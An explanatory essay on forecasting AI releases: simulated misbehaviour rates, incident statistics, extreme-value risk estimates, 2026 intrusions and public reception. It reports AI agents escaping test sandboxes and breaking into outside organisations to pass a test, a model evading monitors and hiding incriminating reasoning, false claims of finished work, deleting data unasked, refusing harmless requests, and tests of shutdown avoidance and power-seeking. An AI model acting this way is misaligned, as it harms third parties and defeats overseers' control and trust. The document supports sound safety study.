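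OpenAI made its July forecasts more carefully in one respect, comparing a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5 so that errors common to both would largely cancel. It also reported its median error in reproducing GPT-5.5's known rates, which was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast about 40% more disallowed sexual content, about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. But OpenAI called a change significant if it had less than a 10% chance of arising from noise, and did not correct for testing many behaviours at once. With 20 behaviours, that rule could produce up to two false alarms on average.

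The GPT-5.6 simulation contained no calculator hacking. The earlier version of the method forecast very little of it for GPT-5.4 and was wrong by a factor of 21, so this result needs checking against real traffic before anyone treats the problem as solved.

For coding agents, OpenAI reports a rough comparison with real use. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use of the model. This is the best evidence so far that the method can forecast agents' behaviour, though it covers only use inside the company. The simulated sessions were also somewhat easier to recognise as simulated this time, and GPT-5.6 Sol mistook them for real ones in 42% of cases.

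OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to test GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things in its reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to avoid detection in tests. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, as OpenAI's monitors for coding agents did in the GPT-5.6 tests, some of the drop could be due to misbehaviour it no longer detected. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

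## Forecasting safety incidents from past ones

OpenAI doesn't expect deployment simulation to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and many incidents people worry about are much rarer than that. For those, forecasters often instead count the past releases that led to such an incident, or the incidents in a public database. How much these counts help depends mostly on how common the incident is.

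### Frequent, near-certain and rare incidents

Minor failures are common in any widely used model, such as inventing facts, refusing harmless requests and claiming to have finished work that it hasn't. The next model will almost certainly do all of these at least once, so counting the past releases that did them doesn't improve the forecast. The useful quantity is the rate per conversation, which a developer can forecast from the last model's rate or from a simulation.

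Other incidents are nearly certain at each release, such as testers finding a way past the new model's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has reported finding such ways in model after model. A count of past releases predicts these incidents well. If testers succeeded with all of a developer's last ten models, the rule for short records gives a probability of 11/12, or 92%, that they will succeed with the next one.

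There is also a good reason to expect success, which is that attackers can keep trying. If one attempt in 10,000 works, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100,000 works is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100,000 ≈ 99.995%

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, also found in experiments on Claude models that the overall risk could be high even when no single request worked reliably. But a forecast that testers will succeed is of little use to someone deciding whether to launch, because a count of successes doesn't show how many hours of expert work the testers will need or how much harm the method allows.

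Rare, severe incidents are the hardest to forecast because a developer's record usually contains none.

### An event that has never happened

The rule for short records, (k + 1)/(n + 2), is Laplace's rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It assumes that the forecaster starts out treating every possible chance of an incident per launch as equally likely. If a developer has made ten launches without a certain kind of incident, the rule gives a probability of 1/12, or 8.3%, that the next launch will have one.

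The zero-event bound doesn't require any starting beliefs. It is the highest value of θ at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of occurring. For ten launches,

(1 − θ)¹⁰ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

For long records the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean launches | Laplace's rule | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 45% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 26% |
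| 20 | 4.5% | 14% |
| 60 | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

To bring the bound down to 1%, a developer would need about 300 clean launches.

Both calculations assume that every launch carries the same risk, that one launch's outcome doesn't affect another's, and that somebody would have noticed an incident. Laplace's rule also assumes that the forecaster began with no idea of the rate, so she gave the first launch a 50% chance of an incident, which is implausibly high for a catastrophe. If she had instead started at 1%, with as much confidence as if she had already seen 100 launches, her forecast after ten clean launches would be (0 + 1)/(10 + 100), or 0.9%. The ten launches barely changed her forecast, and nearly all of the difference between 0.9% and Laplace's 8.3% comes from what she believed beforehand.

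The upper bound avoids this problem, but it means only that ten launches without an incident can't rule out an incident rate as high as 26%. It isn't a forecast that the next launch has a 26% chance of an incident, and it doesn't mean that the true rate is 95% likely to be below 26%.

The assumption that every launch carries equal risk is also doubtful, even if the new model is no less safe than earlier ones, because it may get more use. Suppose the last ten models had no incidents and the next will get as much use as all ten combined. If risk grows with use, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a program that has never failed gives a 1 in 2 chance of an incident, while counting launches gives 1 in 12.

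### Forecasts of the total number of incidents

Because a single developer's record is short, some researchers use public databases that cover the whole field. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect news reports of harm involving AI.

A team at a forecasting hackathon fitted a Poisson regression to the AI Incident Database's yearly totals. In this model, the expected number of incidents grows by a constant percentage each year, but the team let that percentage change in 2021, when the totals began rising faster. They gave recent years more weight and scaled up the latest year to allow for late reports. They then ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions to get a range of outcomes. They forecast that yearly incidents would be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030, which is growth of about 43% to 62% a year over five years.

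The team also made forecasts for 2022 to 2024 using only earlier data. Its model didn't beat a simple extension of the recent average in every year, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. The team used the errors from those three years to set the width of its range, so nobody has yet tested the range on new data.

Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, used the OECD monitor. It recorded about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018 and more than 500 a month by late 2023, with a peak of 844 in early 2024. They extended the series with exponential smoothing, which averages past months and gives older ones less and less weight. They described three scenarios for 2030:

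- more than 2,500 a month if adoption goes unchecked
- about 1,000 a month with moderate growth
- fewer than today if regulation is strong.

They attached no probabilities to these scenarios, which together allow for almost any outcome. They also gave an example of how quickly such a trend can reverse. Prompts for getting past ChatGPT's safeguards were multiplying online until June 2023, when OpenAI released an update that made them harder to use. Their number then fell, which an extrapolation from May would not have predicted.

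### What a total mixes together

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count combines at least three things. Roughly,

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm that gets reported

If use doubles, harm per use halves, and reporters cover three times as large a share of cases, the number of reported incidents triples even though the technology has become safer.

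Their main example is how chatbots respond to people in the United States who talk about suicide or self-harm. They counted cases in the OECD monitor, then separately estimated the number of such conversations and the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
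| Separate individual cases among them | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

According to the estimates, total harm rose by about 70% and the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. Someone who looked only at the entries would conclude that the problem had become almost ten times worse.

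The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. They also took the rates of bad responses from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, so the totals are probably too high. Allowing for uncertainty, they give a 59% probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell, and 10% that both rose. In most of the remaining cases, the trend is too unclear to classify.

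The databases also count differently. According to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues' *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm (its monitor lists potential dangers separately, as hazards). There is no agreed rule on whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. Dates can also mislead. The OECD's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September but covers events between April and July.

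Even a perfect forecast of total incidents would be little help in predicting the risk of a single release. The databases cover every kind of AI, including face recognition and self-driving cars, and most entries are unrelated to any particular launch. To estimate the risk of a developer's next model from a total of 1,000 incidents a month, a forecaster would also need to know what share involve that developer's models, how widely people will use the new one, and whether it is safer than the last. The total is more useful to a regulator deciding how many investigators to hire.

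### From a small test to a large deployment

A developer can learn more about rare failures by testing the new model, if the developer can estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in the test. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, borrowed a method for this from extreme-value statistics, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

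An ordinary safety test records whether each request produced a bad answer, so if none of 1,000 requests did, the result is zero. But each request still has some probability of producing a bad answer, even if it is one in a million. Jones and colleagues call this the request's elicitation probability. The developer can measure it by asking for many answers to the same request, or by calculating how likely a specific bad answer is from the model's word-by-word probabilities. Even when all 1,000 answers are harmless, the largest of these probabilities show how close the model came to failing.

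The forecast depends on how those largest numbers grow as the sample grows. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large *n*

−log p(n) = C × n^(−d)

where C and d are constants. On a suitable scale this is a straight line, and they fit it to the ten highest values in the test. They then extend the line to as many requests as the model will receive after release. The following figures are invented:

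| Request | Chance of a bad answer |
|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, −log p falls by a third, where p is the probability that the worst request produces a bad answer. No request in the test came close to producing a bad answer, but the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 requests will do so about once in every 60 tries.

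To check the method, they had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 requests, forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared this with the measured value. Of the forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the measured value. That share rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000.

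A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, did worse. Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it in a safety forecast, and this method underestimated it 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

The extreme-value method's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms, but a tiny probability matters when a model answers billions of requests.

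Jones and colleagues also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for different jobs and gave the model multiple-choice questions under each. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Both methods were less accurate on the questions a developer most needs to forecast, those where no instructions in the small test had led to a bad choice. The errors there were 14 points and 18 points for the simpler method.

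The method relies on several assumptions:

- Requests after release come from the same distribution as those in the test.
- Attackers don't adapt to the model.
- The ten highest values already follow the line that the rarest ones will follow.
- The developer knows which bad behaviour to look for.

A developer can make its test requests more like real ones by drawing them from earlier users' conversations, but it can do little about attackers who adapt. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, while going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues think the trend line can be extended that far, but they haven't tested it.

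### The intrusions of 2026

In 2026 the public learned that AI agents from several developers had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations, though no one had told them to attack those targets. These cases are a hard test for forecasters who rely on counts of past incidents.

The first incident to become public was at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents taking a very difficult hacking test escaped their isolated environment, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and attacked the platform to help them pass the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack came from its own models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

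This led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a test environment run by a contractor, Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake. Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies during Irregular's tests, and that Meta had disclosed a similar incident in August.

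OpenAI then reviewed its earlier training and testing and found that an agent had gotten into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* dates the intrusion to 18 June. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

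| Intrusion | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 30 July | At least 3 months for the earliest |
| Google, three companies | May | 18 September | About 4 months |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | 23 September | 97 days |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | 5 days |
| Meta | By late July | August | Unclear |

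The delay was shortest in the one case where the victim is known to have noticed the attack on its own. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't detected anything, and neither had the Australian government. Developers found the other intrusions by searching old records, and mostly began searching because of Hugging Face. So the public count jumped between July and September partly because people had started looking, and at least three of the developers had already had an intrusion by the end of June.

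Developers also had some choice over whether and when to report incidents. Google said it hadn't needed to announce its incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in mid-August but didn't email the Australian agency until 10 September.

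### The forecast on 1 July

None of these cases was public on 1 July 2026. A forecaster looking at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta over the first half of the year would have counted no intrusions of this kind in 24 developer-months (four developers for six months each). Laplace's rule would have given a 1/26, or 4%, chance of a given developer having one in a given month, with an upper bound of 12%.

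In fact, at least three of those months contained an intrusion: April for Anthropic, May for Google and June for OpenAI. With those three counted, Laplace's rule gives 4/26, or 15%, which is four times the forecast from the public record and above its upper bound. The arithmetic behind that forecast was correct, but it relied on the assumption that somebody would have noticed any incident and reported it in time.

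A forecaster can adjust for incidents that stay hidden. If each incident has a 50% chance of becoming public, ten launches without a public incident are consistent with an incident rate of up to 52% instead of 26%, and the forecast from Laplace's approach rises from 8% to 17%. The forecaster can also leave out the most recent launches, since their incidents may not be public yet. Neither correction was easy to make in July, because nobody outside the companies had a good estimate of how many intrusions stayed hidden or for how long.

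Delays in disclosure also affect how forecasts are graded. Suppose a forecaster had predicted in April, May and June that no new intrusion would become public within 90 days of happening. She would have been right about Anthropic's earliest incident, Google's incident and the Medicare portal, even though all three had happened. Forecasters should say whether they are predicting that incidents will happen or that they will become public.

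Whether these cases belong in a release record is also debatable. The developers found them in training and testing, before or apart from public release, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. A strict count of incidents caused by released models could have stayed at zero throughout. But the models behind Anthropic's incidents included Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, and a forecaster who ignored what they did in testing would discard some of the best evidence about what they can do.

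Anthropic's review also found that such behaviour can be rare, affecting six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. If runs were independent, a check of 1,000 would have missed the problem 96% of the time. Four of the six involved the same exercise and the same victim, so the runs weren't fully independent, which makes a small sample even more likely to miss the problem.

### One contractor, four developers

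When Anthropic made its disclosure, nine days after OpenAI's, the law firm Lowenstein advised clients that two cases "do not establish an industry pattern". As a statement about counts, this was reasonable. By 18 September four developers had disclosed intrusions, and The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reported Irregular's confirmation that breaches at all four came from the same issue in its tests. (OpenAI's was presumably a separate case from Hugging Face, where the agents had started from OpenAI's own systems.)

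Clean records from several developers are weaker evidence of low risk if the developers share a contractor. Suppose four developers have each made ten launches without an intrusion. If their risks are independent, that is 40 clean launches, and the upper bound on the risk per launch is 7%. If all of the risk comes from a mistake by one contractor that affects either all of them or none, the 40 launches may provide little more evidence than ten, and the bound is closer to 26%. The developers had some shared causes of failure and some separate ones, so the right bound was somewhere between the two.

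Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google had been one of the only AI companies not to have disclosed a security lapse. In August, a forecaster looking only at Google's record would have found no disclosed lapses. If she had known that Google used the same contractor as Anthropic, she should have expected a similar incident at Google. That incident had already happened three months earlier.

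The shared cause also makes the incidents hard to count. Counting the organisations that Anthropic's and Google's models broke into gives six, counting developers gives four, and counting causes gives one for everything that happened in Irregular's tests. The number of causes is probably the most useful for forecasting the next release, because Irregular says it has fixed all the known problems. If it has, the six victims are weak evidence that the same mistake will happen again, but better evidence that developers can share a weakness for months without knowing it.

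The Hugging Face attack had specific causes, and OpenAI's records contained signs of it well before July. Its agents first used the message board on 12 May, reached the internet on 26 May and gained administrator access to an internal service on 26 June. One team at the company saw some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs. On 1 July the public count was still zero, but someone who knew what was in OpenAI's records would have had good reason to put the chance of an intrusion far above 4%.

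## Forecasting how a release will be received

Reactions to a release are easier to observe than most safety incidents, because people who dislike a new model usually complain in public within days. A forecaster therefore has many past reactions to learn from. GPT-5's launch in August 2025 is a useful test of whether those reactions help predict the next one, since the model's capability was close to trend but it was received differently from OpenAI's earlier releases.

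### What to score

Before a launch, a forecaster has to turn "reception" into questions with definite answers. These are some possibilities:

| Part of reception | A question with a definite answer | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Preference rankings | Will the model be first on a named leaderboard on a named date? | Frequent user votes since 2023 |
| Complaints | Will the share of negative posts rise by more than 5 points? | Dozens of releases, but fewer than ten from any one developer |
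| Reversals | Will the developer restore an old model within 30 days? | A handful of cases |
| Usage and revenue | Will annualised revenue pass a stated figure by a stated date? | Irregular company announcements |
| Market prices | Will long-term bond yields fall over the next 15 trading days? | Daily prices, but releases overlap |
| Press attention | How many articles will a named list of outlets publish in a week? | Long archives, but no agreed rule on what to count |

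Among measures of how a release is received, rankings and complaints have the most usable records. Revenue is hard to attribute to one launch because most customers were already paying for earlier models. Total revenue is also hard to forecast, and respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted it much less accurately than benchmark scores.

### Thirty-five releases on Reddit

The longest record of complaints is in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), which covers 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities between October 2022 and December 2025. A language model labelled posts as positive, neutral or negative about the AI model they mentioned, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators. The researchers compared the posts before and after each of 35 releases, and for 17 of them the mix of opinions changed by more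 than chance would easily explain.

For OpenAI, the share of negative posts changed as follows:

| Release | Change in negative share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −3.6 |
| GPT-4o | +1.6 |
| o1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | −1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | −2.5 |
| o3 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5 | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | −4.3 |

(The table omits GPT-3.5, the first model in ChatGPT, because the researchers had only 47 earlier posts to compare it with.)

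The first six figures have an average of −1.6 and a standard deviation of 1.7. A forecaster who knew them before GPT-5 came out could have used the formula for a short record to get a 95% interval of about −6.4 to +3.2 for that release. The actual change was +10.3. Adding GPT-5 to the record would have widened the interval for GPT-5.1 to about −12 to +13, which contains every figure in the table, including the one for GPT-5.1.

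A simple backtest on the same data compares two forecasting rules. One predicts no change in the negative share at each release, and the other predicts the average change at the developer's earlier releases.

| Developer | Releases forecast | Average error, no change | Average error, mean of earlier changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 | 7 | 3.4 points | 3.4 points |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 to Claude 4.5 | 5 | 6.0 points | 6.6 points |

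Knowing how people had reacted to a developer's earlier releases didn't improve the forecast. There were too few releases to rule out a small benefit, and the releases aren't independent. For example, GPT-4.1 and o3 came out two days apart, so their figures come mostly from the same posts. Reddit users are also probably more technical than most people who use these models.

### GPT-5 and the loss of GPT-4o

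GPT-5's launch date was fairly predictable. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so traders usually read a price of 75 cents as a 75% chance. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* reported that Polymarket, one of the largest such markets, gave a 75% chance of a release by 10 August 2025. OpenAI released the model on 7 August.

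OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which caused much of the anger. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. A member of OpenAI's technical staff also posted disparaging remarks about the model or the people campaigning to keep it under the hashtag #Keep4o.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied about 1,500 posts from that campaign on X. Some users depended on GPT-4o for their work. They had learned its quirks and built processes around its output, and its removal without warning wasted that effort. Others were attached to the model and compared its removal to losing a trusted colleague. Many in both groups objected that they had no choice.

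Comments from the days after the switch show the same mixture. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and wanted the option to use the earlier model again. An English-speaking user complained that the new model was poor at reasoning and contradicted itself, and also wanted the old one back as an option.

OpenAI gave in and restored GPT-4o for paying users, but people kept describing its successors as "cold" and "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this claim and concluded that the newer models were not less empathetic. If that is right, OpenAI could have tested GPT-5 for empathy before launch, found nothing wrong and still faced the same complaint. Testing a new model also can't measure how much people will miss the old one.

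GPT-5's reception did not match its measured capability. It scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Extending the frontier trend of about 15 points a year from o1's score in December 2024 gives 152, so GPT-5 was about seven weeks behind the trend. The 15-point rate was estimated later, so this compares GPT-5 with the trend, not with a forecast anyone made. Such a small shortfall seems unlikely to explain why GPT-5 had the largest rise in negative posts of the OpenAI releases in the table.

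GPT-5's reception wasn't a disaster by other measures either. The number of Reddit posts in the comparison rose by only 20% after its release, less than after any of the previous six. This may understate the reaction, because the comparison leaves out posts that mention more than one model, such as a complaint that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o. OpenAI's revenue also kept growing. A forecast of "a bad reception" could therefore be judged right or wrong, depending on the measure.

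### What OpenAI changed afterwards

GPT-5.1 followed in November 2025, and the share of negative posts fell by 4.3 points while the share of positive ones rose by 3.1. Rahimzadeh and colleagues think this was mostly because anger faded, since complaints about removed features and lost emotional connection became much rarer. Several narrower complaints about the product increased.

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 was a better test of whether it had learned from the backlash. This time, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, users got about two weeks' notice. OpenAI also acknowledged that some had needed more time to move their work to another model, and that some had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. Users had been given six more months with the model after OpenAI first removed it.

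OpenAI responded to the earlier reaction by changing how it retired the model, but it didn't change its decision to retire it. Two weeks' notice is still short for someone who has built a business process around a model. The campaign continued through the retirement, as anyone who had followed the first removal could have predicted.

It would have been harder to predict whether OpenAI would back down again. It had reversed its only previous attempt to remove this model, so the rule for short records gives a probability of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67%, for another reversal. But the two attempts were not exchangeable, because by February OpenAI had given notice and users had been able to try the alternatives for half a year.

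### Betting on rankings and release dates

Prediction markets also take bets on which company or model will be "best" on a given date. DeFi Rate, a site that covers these markets, explains that the contracts depend on which model ranks first on the text leaderboard of Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. The December contracts it describes use the ranking without "style control", an adjustment for features such as length and formatting. Bets on a model could therefore lose even if it led the coding leaderboard or the adjusted text leaderboard.

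A forecast of first place must also account for rivals. Suppose a developer expects its new model to be rated 1,500 on the settlement date and the best rival 1,490, with independent, normally distributed errors that each have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard deviation of the gap is then √(15² + 15²), or about 21 points, and the chance of finishing ahead is 68%. Even if the developer knew its own rating would be exactly 1,500, the chance would be only 75%. The remaining uncertainty comes from the rival, which might release a new model the day before the contract settles.

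No published study seems to have measured the calibration of markets on AI rankings or release dates. The nearest is Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, which analysed 353 million trades on Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi. Le modelled the true probability P of an event with a market price of p as

log(P/(1 − P)) = a + b × log(p/(1 − p))

If a is 0 and b is 1, prices match the true probabilities. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, and if b is below 1, they are too extreme. For Kalshi contracts between two days and a week from closing, b was 1.83 for politics and 1.04 for sports. The study has no separate category for technology launches. On Polymarket they fall under "Other", which Le left out of the comparison.

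For example, with *a* set to 0, the slope for politics would turn the 75% price for GPT-5's release into 88%, while the slope for sports would leave it at about 76%. Nobody knows which of these categories a model launch resembles more, so even interpreting a market price depends on the choice of reference class. A very low price probably overstates the chance of an event. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found that Kalshi's prices are informative and become more accurate as closing approaches, but that cheap contracts win far less often than buyers need to break even.

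Release-date markets may also include traders who already know the answer. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. OpenAI later fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, the data company Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts on OpenAI-related events, including GPT-5's release date.

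The flags are suspicions based on signs such as account age and bet size. If some are right, insiders make release-date prices more accurate, which helps anyone who only wants to know the date. But an accurate price would then be poor evidence that past releases help people forecast the next one.

### Bond yields around releases

Financial markets provide a record of reactions to releases that doesn't depend on social media posts. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, since revised to cover releases up to December 2025, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined US government bonds on and around 30 release dates from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They chose bonds because share prices also reflect expected profits, while the yield on a safe bond depends more directly on how investors value money in the future.

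Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Much of the fall came in the two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models. To see whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi picked random trading days from the same years 5,000 times and repeated the calculation. After correction for testing many maturities, the result was significant for a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release (p = 0.039) but not for a window of 30 (p = 0.13).

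Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. For 17 releases, the median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the release, and for the other 13 it moved later. Yields fell significantly only in the first group, with p-values of 0.007 and 0.040 for the two windows. In an earlier version of the paper, they had found that yields fell around releases in 2023 and 2024. In the revision, yields also fell around the 2025 releases in the first group, which is some evidence that the pattern repeats.

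A forecaster couldn't easily use it, though, because the division relies on Metaculus forecasts from up to 15 trading days after the release. On launch day, nobody knows which group a model will join. Many of the releases are also close together. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came out two days before GPT-5, so their windows are almost identical. The study can't show how much of a movement in August 2025 was a response to GPT-5.

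Past releases show the direction of the average response, which theory had not established. If investors expected AI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, they would have less reason to save, and yields should rise. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields rise around releases of open-weight models, whose developers publish the model's weights, but fall around releases of closed models. A forecaster who grouped both kinds of release together would have combined opposite responses.

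Economists disagree about why yields fall. Investors may expect less growth or think extreme outcomes less likely, but good news about AI might also make government debt safer or shift wealth towards people who save more. The S&P 500 and the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for many AI developers, showed no sustained response in either group. Investors may have expected the releases, so the lack of a sustained response doesn't mean that they ignored them.

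### How expectations cancel the record

People judge a new model partly by what they expected, and they base their expectations on earlier models. This makes reception harder to forecast than a score. In a very simplified version,

reaction = k × (measured quality − expected quality)

where k is how strongly people respond to a surprise. A model that scores 150 is a pleasant surprise to people who expected 145 and a disappointment to those who expected 155. If everyone extends the same trend correctly, the average surprise is zero, and the trend can't tell a forecaster whether the next one will be good or bad. It predicts the score well and the reaction badly for the same reason. A past record could still help if people misread it in a consistent way, for example by always expecting too much from a new version number.

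The developer can also raise expectations itself. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it demonstrated real-time voice conversation and video, much of which users couldn't yet try. The share of Reddit posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest change in any theme Rahimzadeh and colleagues measured. Most of these posts were not complaints about the quality of the model's text. Many users later became attached to GPT-4o, so disappointment at its launch was a poor predictor of how they would feel a year later.

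Decisions about the product can matter as much as the model. The most favourable shift in the Reddit data followed Claude 4, when the negative share fell by 10.5 points. Anthropic had made its coding tool, Claude Code, generally available at the same time, and much of the praise was about coding. After DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1, the number of posts in the comparison rose from 119 to 2,253 and the negative share rose by 16 points. Many people admired the model, but the service kept failing under the demand. Knowing both models' exact test scores would have given a forecaster little reason to expect such different receptions.

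Some causes of a release's reception appear only after launch. Claude 4.1 was the only Claude release with a significant rise in negative posts, partly because a fault degraded its answers more than three weeks after launch.

### Complaints that recur

Some reactions are nevertheless quite predictable. Complaints about access, outages or usage limits increased after the releases of GPT-4o, Claude 4, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3, which came from four different developers. Rahimzadeh and colleagues chose these releases for close study because reactions to them were distinctive, so these releases aren't a random sample. Still, people will very likely complain about access to the next popular model. The useful forecast is how large the problem will be, as it is when predicting whether testers will get past a model's safeguards.

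Objections to the loss of a familiar model are a more useful case, because they depend on something the developer controls. The evidence comes mainly from two removals of one model, and many of the same people objected both times, so it isn't enough to estimate a precise probability. But the reasons Lai found for objecting would apply to any model that people have used daily for a year, however good its replacement is.

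The forecast should be conditional on what the developer does with the old model. If it withdraws a widely used model on the day it launches a new one, without notice or a way to keep the old one, a strong backlash is likely even if the new model scores better. The developer knows before launch whether it plans to do this, but outsiders may not find out until the presentation.

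## The argument that each release is new

Every forecast from a release record assumes that the next release will resemble earlier ones in some way that matters. Some people who study AI doubt this. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A record supports a forecast only if the next release comes from a process similar to the one behind the earlier releases.
2. Each frontier release changes something that affects the outcome.
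3. Nobody can tell beforehand which change will matter.
4. The record therefore supports little about the next release.

Few people make the argument in exactly this form, but Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic came close in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They accept that developers can predict a large model's loss, its average error at guessing the next piece of text. But they think developers can't predict the model's specific abilities, what people will ask it or how it will answer. They argue that the steady fall in loss encourages developers to build larger models quickly, while the surprises make it hard to foresee the consequences of deploying them.

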